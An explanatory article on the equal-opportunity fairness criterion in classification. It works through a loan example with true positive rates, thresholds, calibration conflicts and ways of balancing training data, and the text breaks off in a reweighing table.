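# Equal opportunity in classification: when fair training data gives fair predictions

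## Classifiers, groups and error rates

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions about people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It requires that people who deserve a favourable decision receive one at the same rate in every group, where the groups might be men and women, or people of different races.

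The criterion applies to a model's decisions, but much practical work on fairness happens earlier, in the training data. For example, an engineer who notices that the records contain few people from one group, or few good outcomes among them, might add or reweight records before training. The reasoning is that an accurate model trained on balanced data should make fair decisions. Testing that reasoning requires a few terms. Most of them are percentages that describe the same people but use different totals, and the easiest mistake is to confuse those totals.

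### What a classifier learns from

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, and a lender needs only two, approve and refuse. The rule uses features, X, which are facts the lender has on the day of the application, such as income, existing debts and payment history. The lender wants to predict whether the applicant will repay. The outcome, once recorded, is the label, Y, with Y = 1 for a loan repaid and Y = 0 for a default. The model's prediction of the label, Ŷ, is also the decision, so Ŷ = 1 means approval.

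"Positive" here always means the favourable case. Credit specialists often treat default as the positive class instead, and the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns that this swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative".

A learning algorithm takes a file of past cases, each with its features and label, and returns a rule whose predictions fit the recorded labels well. The rule usually combines a score, which rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and a threshold, the score above which the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues use the FICO score from American lending as their example. Raising the threshold rejects more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid.

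Checking a classifier for fairness requires one more column in the data, the protected attribute A, which records a trait such as sex or race. A group is everyone with the same value of A.

The file may also contain different proportions of each kind of person than the population on which the lender will use the model. Statisticians call these proportions a distribution, and those in the file are the training distribution. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usable records therefore come from applicants whom an earlier model rated as the safest, and that testing a new model on them overstates how well it will do on everyone who applies. The paper could check this against real loans because a lender had approved one set of them at random.

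Rebalancing deliberately creates the same kind of mismatch. When an engineer doubles the records of a scarce group, the resulting training distribution doesn't match any real pool of applicants. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies the effect of adding artificial records. Because of this mismatch, it lets the training distribution vary but always measures fairness on the true one.

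### A thousand loan applicants

Take a lender with 1,000 applicants. Suppose that for every one of them, including those whom the lender will refuse, the answer to "would this person repay?" is available, and that the lender's decision does not alter it. (The second supposition is standard and often false. *Classification* gives the case of a student whom a model flags as likely to drop out, who then gets help and stays.)

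Group 0 has 600 applicants, of whom 300 would repay. Group 1 has 400 applicants, of whom 80 would repay. The lender's model approves 252 of the repayers and 48 of the non-repayers in group 0, and 50 of the repayers and 14 of the non-repayers in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Repayers approved | 252 | 50 | 302 |
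| Non-repayers approved | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 16% | 36.4% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Precision | 84% | 78.1% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 89% | 86% |

The base rate is the share of a group that would repay. It is a property of the applicants, so the choice of model or threshold does not affect it.

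The selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves. It is 50% in group 0 (300 of 600) and 16% in group 1 (64 of 400). An outsider would probably notice this 34-point gap first. But a model that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 30 points, because it would approve exactly the repayers, who make up 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. You cannot separate the model's errors from a difference between the applicants using selection rates alone.

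The true positive rate covers only people who would repay. Of the 300 such people in group 0, the model approves 252, or 84%. Of the 80 in group 1, it approves 50, or 62.5%. An applicant who would repay therefore has a 37.5% chance of refusal in group 1, compared with 16% in group 0. The difference between the two true positive rates, 21.5 percentage points, is the equal-opportunity gap. A perfect model would have no gap, because it would approve everyone in both groups who would repay.

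The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the model approves. It is 16% in group 0 (48 of 300) and 4.4% in group 1 (14 of 320). The model therefore approves a smaller share of group 1 among both people who would repay and people who would default, which is what a stricter standard produces.

Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. It is 252 of 300 (84%) in group 0 and 50 of 64 (about 78%) in group 1. The model is stricter with group 1, but its approvals there are wrong slightly more often. Non-repayers outnumber repayers by four to one in that group, so even a low false positive rate results in a fair number of wrong approvals.

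Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, counting both approvals of repayers and refusals of non-repayers. The model gets 504 decisions right in group 0 and 356 in group 1, for a total of 860 out of 1,000. It is more accurate in group 1, even though it treats that group's repayers worse. Refusing everybody in group 1 would be right 80% of the time there, but the true positive rate would be zero. An overall accuracy of 86%, or even equal accuracy in every group, is therefore very weak evidence of how a model treats the people who would repay.

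### The best that the features allow

Knowing how well the best possible model could perform helps show how much of the gap is due to a poor model.

If 100 applicants have the same income, debts and history, and 70 of them will repay, no rule based on those features can tell the 70 from the 30. The most accurate rule approves all 100 and is wrong about 30. Refusing them all would be wrong about 70. Approving 70 of them by lottery would match the share who repay, but it would be wrong about 42 on average, because it would approve 21 defaulters and refuse 21 repayers.

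The Bayes-optimal classifier applies this reasoning to every combination of features, approving when the true chance of repayment is above 50% and refusing when it is below. No other classifier using the same features makes fewer errors. The 50% threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, give the formula for other costs. If a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer, the threshold rises to 80%.

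The 30 mistakes that remain are irreducible error. Averaged over the whole population, this error is the Bayes error, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines as the lowest error rate that anyone can achieve on a given data distribution. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a model's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias comes from using a type of model too simple to express the best rule, variance comes from chance in which cases end up in the training file, and noise is the irreducible part. A more flexible model can reduce bias and a larger file can reduce variance, but neither reduces noise.

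Noise is irreducible only relative to the features. If the lender also recorded how long each of those 100 people had held their job, that might help distinguish the 70 from the 30. Noise can also differ between groups, when the same features predict the outcome better for one group than for the other. Chen and colleagues argue that measuring more variables is then the only remedy that does not make the model worse for somebody. They found accuracy differences of as much as 20% between groups in predicting the deaths of cancer patients, though some of that may come from bias and variance.

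It is hard to tell how much of an error rate is noise because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes, nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier to compare with. Estimates of the Bayes error can also be badly wrong. Ushio and colleagues describe a well-known set of images for which the estimate was higher than the error of an existing model, which is impossible if the estimate is right. The estimate used judgements from people who had seen shrunken versions of the pictures, and so were less sure of what they saw than the original labels warranted.

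### With or without the group as an input

The best classifier also depends on whether the group is one of its inputs. A group-aware model uses A along with the other features to make a decision. A group-blind model makes decisions without A, so it applies one rule to everybody. In the set-up of *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the engineer of a blind model still has A during training and can use it to balance the data or measure the gap.

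Lenders may have legal reasons to prefer blind models. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) barred creditors, with some exceptions, from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The general rule in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a creditor to consider any information that it does not use to discriminate on a prohibited basis.

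Suppose that 30% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers in both groups have a certain payment history. In group 0, that makes 90 repayers and 30 non-repayers, so 75% of the people with this history repay. In group 1, it makes 24 repayers and 32 non-repayers, so only 43% do. The history is equally strong evidence of repayment in both groups, but the repayment rate among people with this history is below one half in group 1 because that group has a lower base rate. If the lender knows only this history and each person's group, the best group-aware rule approves the 120 people in group 0 and refuses the 56 in group 1, including 24 who would have repaid.

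A group-blind rule pools all 176 people and approves them all, because 114 of them, or 65%, repay. The 24 repayers in group 1 now get loans, but the lender makes 62 mistakes instead of 54. Pooling can also hurt repayers in group 0. People with a weaker history might repay just over half the time in group 0 but less than half the time in the two groups combined, and the group-blind rule would then reject them all.

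In real data, other features can predict the protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues call these features "redundant encodings", and because of them, simply deleting the attribute tends not to work. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to one website is almost no evidence of a person's sex, but hundreds of such visits together can be enough to predict it. A group-blind model with enough features can therefore behave almost like a group-aware one.

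The totals in the loan example do not show which kind of model the lender has, but they are close to what a good one would produce. Suppose that in each group the features reduce to a single number, which follows one bell curve among repayers and another of the same width among non-repayers, with peaks two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures a bell curve's width). The features are then equally informative about both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the Bayes-optimal group-aware classifier approves about 84% of repayers in group 0 and 62% in group 1, and is right about 86% of the time. These figures are close to the lender's, so a gap of this size can arise even when the model is optimal and the features work equally well for both groups.

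Under the same assumptions, the lender could close the gap by using group 0's cut-off on that number for both groups. About 17 more repayers in group 1 would get loans, as would about 37 more people who would default. Overall accuracy would drop from 86% to 84%.

Repairing the training data might avoid that trade-off. The lender could add or reweight records until repayers are no longer rare among group 1's records, then train the most accurate model it can on the result, without changing any threshold. Would this close the 21.5-point gap among the next 1,000 applicants?

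## The equal-opportunity criterion and what it cannot show

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity along with a way to achieve it that leaves the training data unchanged. They train the most accurate model they can, measure how often it approves deserving people in each group, and then adjust the thresholds until the rates match. This method is a simpler alternative to rebalancing records in the hope of closing the lender's 21.5-point gap. Closing the gap would also prove less than the name "equal opportunity" suggests.

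### Three definitions

A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Each side of the equation is one group's true positive rate. In the loan example the rates are 84% and 62.5%, so the lender's model fails the criterion. The equation doesn't include people who would default.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which adds a second equation identical to the first except that Y = 0. The lender fails this requirement too, with false positive rates of 16% in group 0 and 4.4% in group 1. Demographic parity ignores the label and requires equal selection rates, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) and Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), which are 50% and 16% for this lender.

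Hardt and colleagues offered their two criteria as replacements for demographic parity, to which they had two objections. One is that it doesn't ensure fairness. Suppose the lender approves all 300 repayers in group 0, then picks 200 people in group 1 by lottery. Both selection rates are 50%, but the lottery picks only about 40 of the 80 repayers in group 1, along with about 160 people who will default. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has too little data on group 1 to tell which applicants will repay.

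The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor, even though such a predictor always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. To approve half of group 1 as well as half of group 0, a lender with perfect foresight would have to make at least 120 loans that it knew would fail.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) connects the criterion to egalitarian philosophers such as Rawls and Dworkin, who held that qualified people should have equal chances to succeed whatever their background. The statistical version is much narrower. "Qualified" means having a positive label, and the criterion does not measure whatever made repayers scarcer in group 1, because that happened earlier. It also does not require anyone to benefit, so a lender that refuses every applicant satisfies all three definitions.

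### A threshold for each group

The repair uses only the model's score and each person's group. Each group has a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of repayers approved (vertical axis) against the share of defaulters approved (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls. The curve starts where the lender approves nobody and ends where it approves everybody.

Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on their curves. If the scores are continuous, each curve passes through every height from 0% to 100%, so an ordinary threshold for each group is enough. The lender then only has to find the height at which its mistakes cost least.

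In the loan example, under the earlier bell-curve assumptions and with both kinds of mistake weighted equally, that height is about 77%. The lender would approve about 232 repayers and 32 defaulters in group 0, and 62 repayers and 34 defaulters in group 1. Accuracy would fall from 86% to about 85%. But part of the gap would close because about 20 repayers in group 0 would lose their loans, while 12 repayers in group 1 would gain them. The lender would now require a 62% chance of repaying from group 0 and 29% from group 1, instead of 50% from both.

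Equalized odds is harder to reach because the groups must also have equal false positive rates. The loan example is easy because the features are equally informative about both groups, so their ROC curves coincide and the same two thresholds also satisfy equalized odds. Usually the curves differ, and they may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem with a lottery. The lender sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for the people in between. The lender can then reach points below the group's curve, so it can bring the group it predicts well down to the level of the group it predicts badly. An equalized-odds classifier can therefore do no better than the lowest curve at each point.

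Both devices raise moral problems of their own, which *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) discusses separately. Group-specific thresholds hold people to different standards, and a lottery can lead to different decisions for two people with the same score in the same group. The repair also requires the lender to use each applicant's group when deciding, which US credit rules generally prohibit for race and sex.

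How much accuracy does the repair lose? Hardt and colleagues prove (as Theorem 5.6) that

loss of the repaired model ≤ loss of the best fair model + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*).

Here R̂ is the model's score and R* is the true probability of a positive label given the features and the group. Within each cell, such as the repayers in group 1, the share of people above a given threshold may differ between the two scores. The distance d is the largest such difference over all cells and thresholds. If d is one percentage point, the repaired model's error rate is at most 2.8 points higher than that of the best model satisfying the same criterion.

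The theorem compares the repaired model with the best *fair* model. It doesn't limit how much requiring fairness can reduce performance, so a repaired model can be close to the best fair one and still perform much worse than the original.

Repairing a classifier using only its output also requires a good score, not just good yes-or-no decisions. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) gives a case where the most accurate classifier just outputs each person's group, although another feature would have predicted the label both accurately and fairly. A repair based only on that output can't use the other feature, so it has to treat everyone the same to be fair.

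That problem seems uncommon in practice. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 trained models on 11 tasks from six datasets. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could match the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. So if the lender is allowed to use applicants' group membership in its decisions, rebalancing the dataset is only worthwhile if it works better than this adjustment, which is already effective and takes very little effort.

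### The price of each criterion in credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850, and the people fall into four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

The study's hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. That is the rate at a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. A wrongly approved loan therefore costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as a wrongly refused one. The study calculated the most profitable thresholds under each rule.

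| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets each group's threshold where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | Uses one threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves the same share of non-defaulters in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Also approves the same share of defaulters in every group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approves the same share of every group | 69.8% |

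Ignoring race barely reduced profit, but black people who would not default still had a much harder time getting a loan than other non-defaulters, as they did under the maximum-profit rule. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it and reduced profit by 7.2% from the maximum, less than a quarter of the loss under demographic parity.

Equalized odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default best among white people. It made the lender classify every group as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. The lender became more cautious as a result, which made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group. Equal opportunity instead let the lender use the extra accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default.

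I wouldn't read these percentages as forecasts for a real bank.

Default on any account is far more common than default on one new loan (about 2% at the same cut-off). The study used the broader measure because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity improves the lender's incentives. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, and can refuse most of its members. Under equal opportunity, it must approve the same share of the people in that group who would repay as it does in other groups. If it can't identify them, it loses money on bad loans, so it gains by collecting better information.

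### Two stories behind the same numbers

Computing a gap in true positive rates requires only people's labels, groups and predictions. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious". They constructed two situations that no oblivious test can distinguish, although many people would judge them differently.

Both situations have two equally sized groups, A = 1 and A = −1, and a label Y that is 1 for repayment and −1 for default. In the first group 88% repay, and in the second 12% do.

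In Scenario I, the lender has two features. X₁ equals A, the applicant's group, and carries no other information about repayment. The language spoken at home might be a real feature of this kind. X₂ is a record of financial behaviour, equal to Y plus random noise, so repayers in both groups have the same spread of records. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, which adds a bonus or penalty for group to each person's record. Using X₂ alone as the score satisfies equalized odds.

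In Scenario II, the group, A, affects a person's wealth, X₃, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is X₃, which does not use the group. But it violates equalized odds, because repayers in the richer group tend to have higher scores. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to subtract A from X₃, which lowers the richer group's scores and raises the poorer group's.

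Two applicants have scores of 1 and −1, and their chances of repaying are 88% and 12%. In Scenario I they could have identical financial records, with X₂ = 0, and differ only in their group. In Scenario II one of them is rich and the other is poor. Scoring them differently looks like profiling in Scenario I but like ordinary lending in Scenario II, where the correction looks like affirmative action.

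The label, the group, the most accurate score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Every error rate and selection rate is therefore the same, so a test based on these quantities that rejects the score in one scenario must also reject it in the other. Adding the features doesn't distinguish the scenarios either, because a single dataset with X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂ is consistent with both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the columns mean or what causes what.

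For this reason Hardt and colleagues treat a gap as a sign that a model needs investigation, not as proof that it is unfair. They also don't take the absence of a gap as proof of fairness. An engineer who rebalances data using only counts of groups and labels faces the same limit, since those counts are also identical in the two scenarios. Narayanan (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people once an organisation uses it.

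### What conflicts with calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of the outcome in each group. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay, whichever group they belong to. Calibration and equal error rates were the competing standards in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

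In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and that people with negative labels do too.

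In the loan example, suppose repayers have the same average score x in both groups, and non-repayers have the same average score y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 in group 1. The first equation gives y = 1 − x and the second gives y = (1 − x)/4. Both hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

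If we require only the condition on repayers, which is the counterpart of equal opportunity for scores, y can differ between groups and the contradiction disappears. For example, if repayers have an average score of 70% in both groups, non-repayers average 30% in group 0 and 7.5% in group 1. The theorem therefore rules out the counterpart of equalized odds but not that of equal opportunity.

Requiring both equal opportunity and calibration may make predictions less accurate. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates. They also showed that any algorithm meeting both conditions does no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions.

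Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. With p for the base rate, every classifier obeys

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

For group 1 of the loan example, this gives 0.25 × 0.28 × 0.625, or 4.4%, as in the table of the lender's results. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With the lender's base rates, group 0's false positive rate would have to be four times group 1's. This difference violates equalized odds but does not affect equal opportunity. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 Florida defendants, in which 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS had about equal precision for both groups at the usual cut-offs, so some difference in its error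 rates was unavoidable.

Equal precision and equal opportunity are arithmetically compatible, but the features may not separate repayers from defaulters well enough to achieve both. For both groups to have a true positive rate and a precision of 84%, the lender could approve only 4% of the defaulters in group 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions, however, a lender that approves 84% of repayers also approves 16% of defaulters.

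Separate thresholds avoid the conflict in a different way, by changing the decisions but not the score, so a calibrated score stays calibrated. However, the lender can no longer apply a single threshold to that score.

The lender could even use a single cut-off if it accepted a less detailed score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a set of decisions could have come from one cut-off on *some* calibrated score if and only if the decisions are reliable enough in each group. For a 50% cut-off, at least half of the approved people in each group must repay and more than half of the refused people must default. The repaired loan decisions easily meet this condition. The lender could replace its detailed scores with two values per group, 88% and 20% in group 0, and 65% and 6% in group 1. These scores would be calibrated, and applying a 50% cut-off to them would satisfy equalized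 odds.

This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because repayers' scores would still average about 73% in group 0 and 51% in group 1. But an applicant in group 1 whose features imply a 30% chance of repaying would now score 65%. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, since a lender's scores can be calibrated even if the lender discards most of what it knows.

### One standard, unequal rates

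The most serious objection to equal opportunity is that a gap can appear even when the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. The lender's near-optimal model, for example, has a gap although it uses a 50% threshold for both groups.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) traces gaps in error rates between groups to how risk is distributed within each group. Its main example is pretrial detention, with reoffending as the positive class. Its "false positive rate" is therefore the share of defendants who were detained among those who would not have reoffended. Equal opportunity, as this report uses the term, requires that rate to be the same for every group.

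Critics argue that discrimination should be judged at the margin, by checking whether the least safe people the lender approves in each group are equally likely to repay. An error rate averages over everybody, including people far from the threshold. If many repayers in group 0 are obviously safe and many in group 1 are borderline, their approval rates will differ even if the lender applies the same threshold to both groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

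In the loan example, suppose that 80 very safe borrowers from group 1 now apply, and the lender approves them all. The group's true positive rate rises from 62.5% to 81%, and the gap shrinks from 21.5 points to less than 3, but the 30 applicants the lender had refused, who would have repaid, still have no loans.

In Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its account of who is harmed fits only this order.) Some white defendants would be detained unnecessarily. And if violent crime mostly harms people in the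 offender's own community, releasing more dangerous people would harm black communities. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a later version of the paper, conclude that common fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are worse on every count than some alternative.

The same data weaken one part of the argument about incentives, the assumption that the model has less information about a group with more errors. In Broward County, the model ranked black defendants by risk slightly better than white defendants, even though black defendants had a higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the rates by making the scores of black defendants less accurate, until they were barely better than guesses. A gap in error rates is therefore poor evidence of missing information, and equal rates can result from a worse model. Equal opportunity still gives a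 lender no incentive to discard information, because a lender that must satisfy it and chooses its thresholds to minimise losses never does better by doing so.

Philosophers disagree about whether error rates matter to fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion necessary for fairness. His argument uses groups formed by assigning people to rooms, rather than real social groups. Hertweck (2023), summarising a paper written with three colleagues, replies that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine-learning systems in use.

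Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, would judge a procedure only by its predictive values, which measure how often its predictions are right in each group. Nobody knows who will repay when the lender decides, so Hinsch considers it odd to measure an applicant's risk of error as if the answer were known. He also argues that unequal true positive rates may only reflect unequal base rates, and he withdraws his earlier defence of true positive rates as a measure of fairness.

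Hinsch's criterion makes group 0 appear to be the one the lender treats unfairly, reversing the earlier result. Of the people the lender refuses, 16% in group 0 would have repaid, compared with 9% in group 1. But predictive values also depend on the distribution of risk. In the bell-curve version of the example, they differ even though the lender uses one threshold and equally informative features. Infra-marginality is therefore as much a problem for Hinsch's criterion as for equal opportunity.

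A better defence of equal opportunity starts with the people the lender wrongly refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Grant's point that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success. Someone in a poor neighbourhood may be certain to repay and have no way to show it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". A common threshold does nothing to correct it, and the true positive rate is calculated over exactly the people it affects. This explains why a repayer in group 1 could reasonably complain about a rule that applies one standard to everybody, but it doesn't show that the lender should equalise the rates regardless of the consequences.

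According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that a decision-maker cares about the groups unequally. The lender makes 48 wrong approvals and 48 wrong refusals in group 0, but 14 wrong approvals and 30 wrong refusals in group 1. As Hellman cautions, this ratio also depends on the base rate, so the difference can suggest unfairness but doesn't establish it.

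Ordinary intuitions don't settle the dispute. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection models. Participants preferred equal accuracy for two racial groups when they had no reason to expect a difference. When models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, participants tended to prefer a joint model, trained on both groups, that kept the difference. The study is weak evidence of what loan applicants would think about true positive rates, because its questions were about accuracy and most recruitment went through a university computing department, graduate residences and data-science groups.

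The disagreement extends to the training data. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped produce the different rearrest rates, but they consider it misleading to call an algorithm or its data unfair for accurately recording existing patterns. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports critics' reply that this view neglects the racism, sexism and economic inequality behind those patterns. If the critics are right, a dataset can be unfair even when every row is accurate.

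## What it can mean for a dataset to be fair

A dataset can't violate equal opportunity, because it contains no decisions, so calling a dataset unfair must mean something else. The criterion is defined using the model's prediction, Ŷ, but the lender's file contains only the features, the label and the group. For the same 1,000 applicants, the gap is 21.5 points under the lender's original model and zero if the lender adjusts its thresholds or refuses everybody. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat such criteria as functions of both the model and the data distribution.

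One way around this might be to use the recorded label in place of the prediction. That works for demographic parity. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) define discrimination both as a difference in base rates for a labelled dataset and as a difference in selection rates for a classifier's predictions. For the lender, these differences are 30 and 34 percentage points. But the same substitution turns equal opportunity's true positive rate into Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), which is 100% for every group. Every dataset would therefore pass, however much its base rates differ.

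A definition of fair data therefore needs some other property, and "balanced" can refer to quite different ones.

### Properties that need no model

The simplest properties are counts. Each row below describes a file with a total weight of 1,000 records. The second and third files are reweighted versions of the loan data, and the last is invented.

| File | Group 0: repay / default | Group 1: repay / default | Base rates |
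|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan data | 300 / 300 | 80 / 320 | 50% and 20% |
| Equal group sizes | 250 / 250 | 100 / 400 | 50% and 20% |
| Equal class sizes | 395 / 242 | 105 / 258 | 62% and 29% |
| Equal groups and equal classes | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 80% and 20% |

If the groups are the same size, they count equally in training, which can help if the model did badly on group 1 because it had seen too little of it. Equalizing group sizes doesn't change the base rates. Equalizing class sizes, so that there are as many repayers as defaulters overall, widens the difference in base rates here from 30 points to 33. A dataset can have equal groups and equal classes and still have base rates of 80% and 20%. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that balancing only the groups or only the classes does not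 make group and label independent.

Equal base rates make the label independent of group membership, but the groups can still differ in size. A dataset with 950 people from group 0 and 50 from group 1 could have a base rate of 38% in both. It would then contain 19 repayers from group 1, which is very few examples from which to learn what repayers in that group look like.

A dataset with equal cells, here 250 people in each combination of group and label, has equal groups, equal classes and equal base rates. Its labels can still be wrong, and the cell sizes don't determine what the people in each cell are like.

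Whether a dataset's labels are correct is a separate question from whether its base rates are equal. The loan data have correct labels by assumption, yet the base rates differ. A dataset can also be given equal base rates by making some of its labels false. Kamiran and Calders call one such method massaging, which changes labels until the base rates match. The number of changes needed in each group is the difference in base rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by their sum, or 0.3 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 72. The lender would relabel the 72 defaulters in group 1 who looked most likely to repay as repayers, and the 72 repayers in group 0 who looked least likely to repay as defaulters. Both base rates would then be 38%, and 144 labels would be false.

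Kamiran and Calders considered less trustworthy labels. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau records a match as successful if the company hired the candidate, but companies had systematically favoured white men for board positions. Changing some of those labels might make them more accurate. As with Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, we can't tell which of these situations a dataset is in from counts of groups and labels.

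The remaining property concerns the people inside the cells. The features have the same distribution in each group once the label is fixed if

A dataset can be called fair if, among examples with the same label, the features have the same distribution in both groups. Formally, P(X | Y = y, A = 0) = P(X | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and y = 1, where X is the features, Y is the label and A is group membership.

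The payment history in the loan example meets this condition even though the base rates are unequal, because 30% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have a good history in both groups. A dataset can fail the condition even when its cells are the same size. Suppose each cell has 250 people, but more people in group 1 rent their homes and the credit bureau doesn't record rent payments, so a good history shows up for 30% of repayers in group 0 and only 15% of repayers in group 1. A lender that approves exactly the people with a good history would then have a 15-point equal-opportunity gap.

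Matching feature distributions come closest to equal opportunity of these properties. A group-blind rule uses only X, so if X has the same distribution among repayers in both groups, any group-blind rule must approve the same share of repayers in each group. A group-aware rule can still produce a gap, as one did in the bell-curve version of the loan example.

Checking this property requires looking at the features together. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that features that are harmless separately can allow the worst possible unfairness together. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" for half the people in every cell. In group 0 the two answers always agree, and in group 1 they always differ. An auditor who compared the groups one feature at a time would find no difference, but a rule that approves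 people whose answers agree would approve everybody in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

### Joint balancing and reweighing

Engineers often aim for equal base rates because they can reach them without collecting new records or changing any labels. Schrouff and colleagues define the result, joint balancing, by a formula. With P for the original distribution and Q for the balanced one, it is

Q(X, Y, A) = P(X, Y, A) · P(Y)P(A) / P(Y, A).

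Since P(X, Y, A) equals P(X | Y, A) · P(Y, A), the right-hand side simplifies to P(X | Y, A) · P(Y) · P(A). Joint balancing therefore removes only the association between group and label. It preserves the distribution of features within each combination of group and label, the overall share of positive labels and the relative sizes of the groups.

Kamiran and Calders's reweighing weights the records so that group and label become independent. Each record's weight is the share of the file that its combination of group and label would have under independence, divided by the share it actually has. In the loan file, group 1 makes up 40% of records and repayers make up 38%, so under independence group 1's repayers would be 0.4 × 0.38 = 15.2% of the file. They are actually 8%, so each gets a weight of 15.2 / 8 = 1.9.

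| Cell | Records | Weight in reweighing | Weighted total | Weight in full balancing | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repay | 300 | 0.76 | 228 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Group 0, default | 300 | 1.24 | 372 | 0.83 | 250 |
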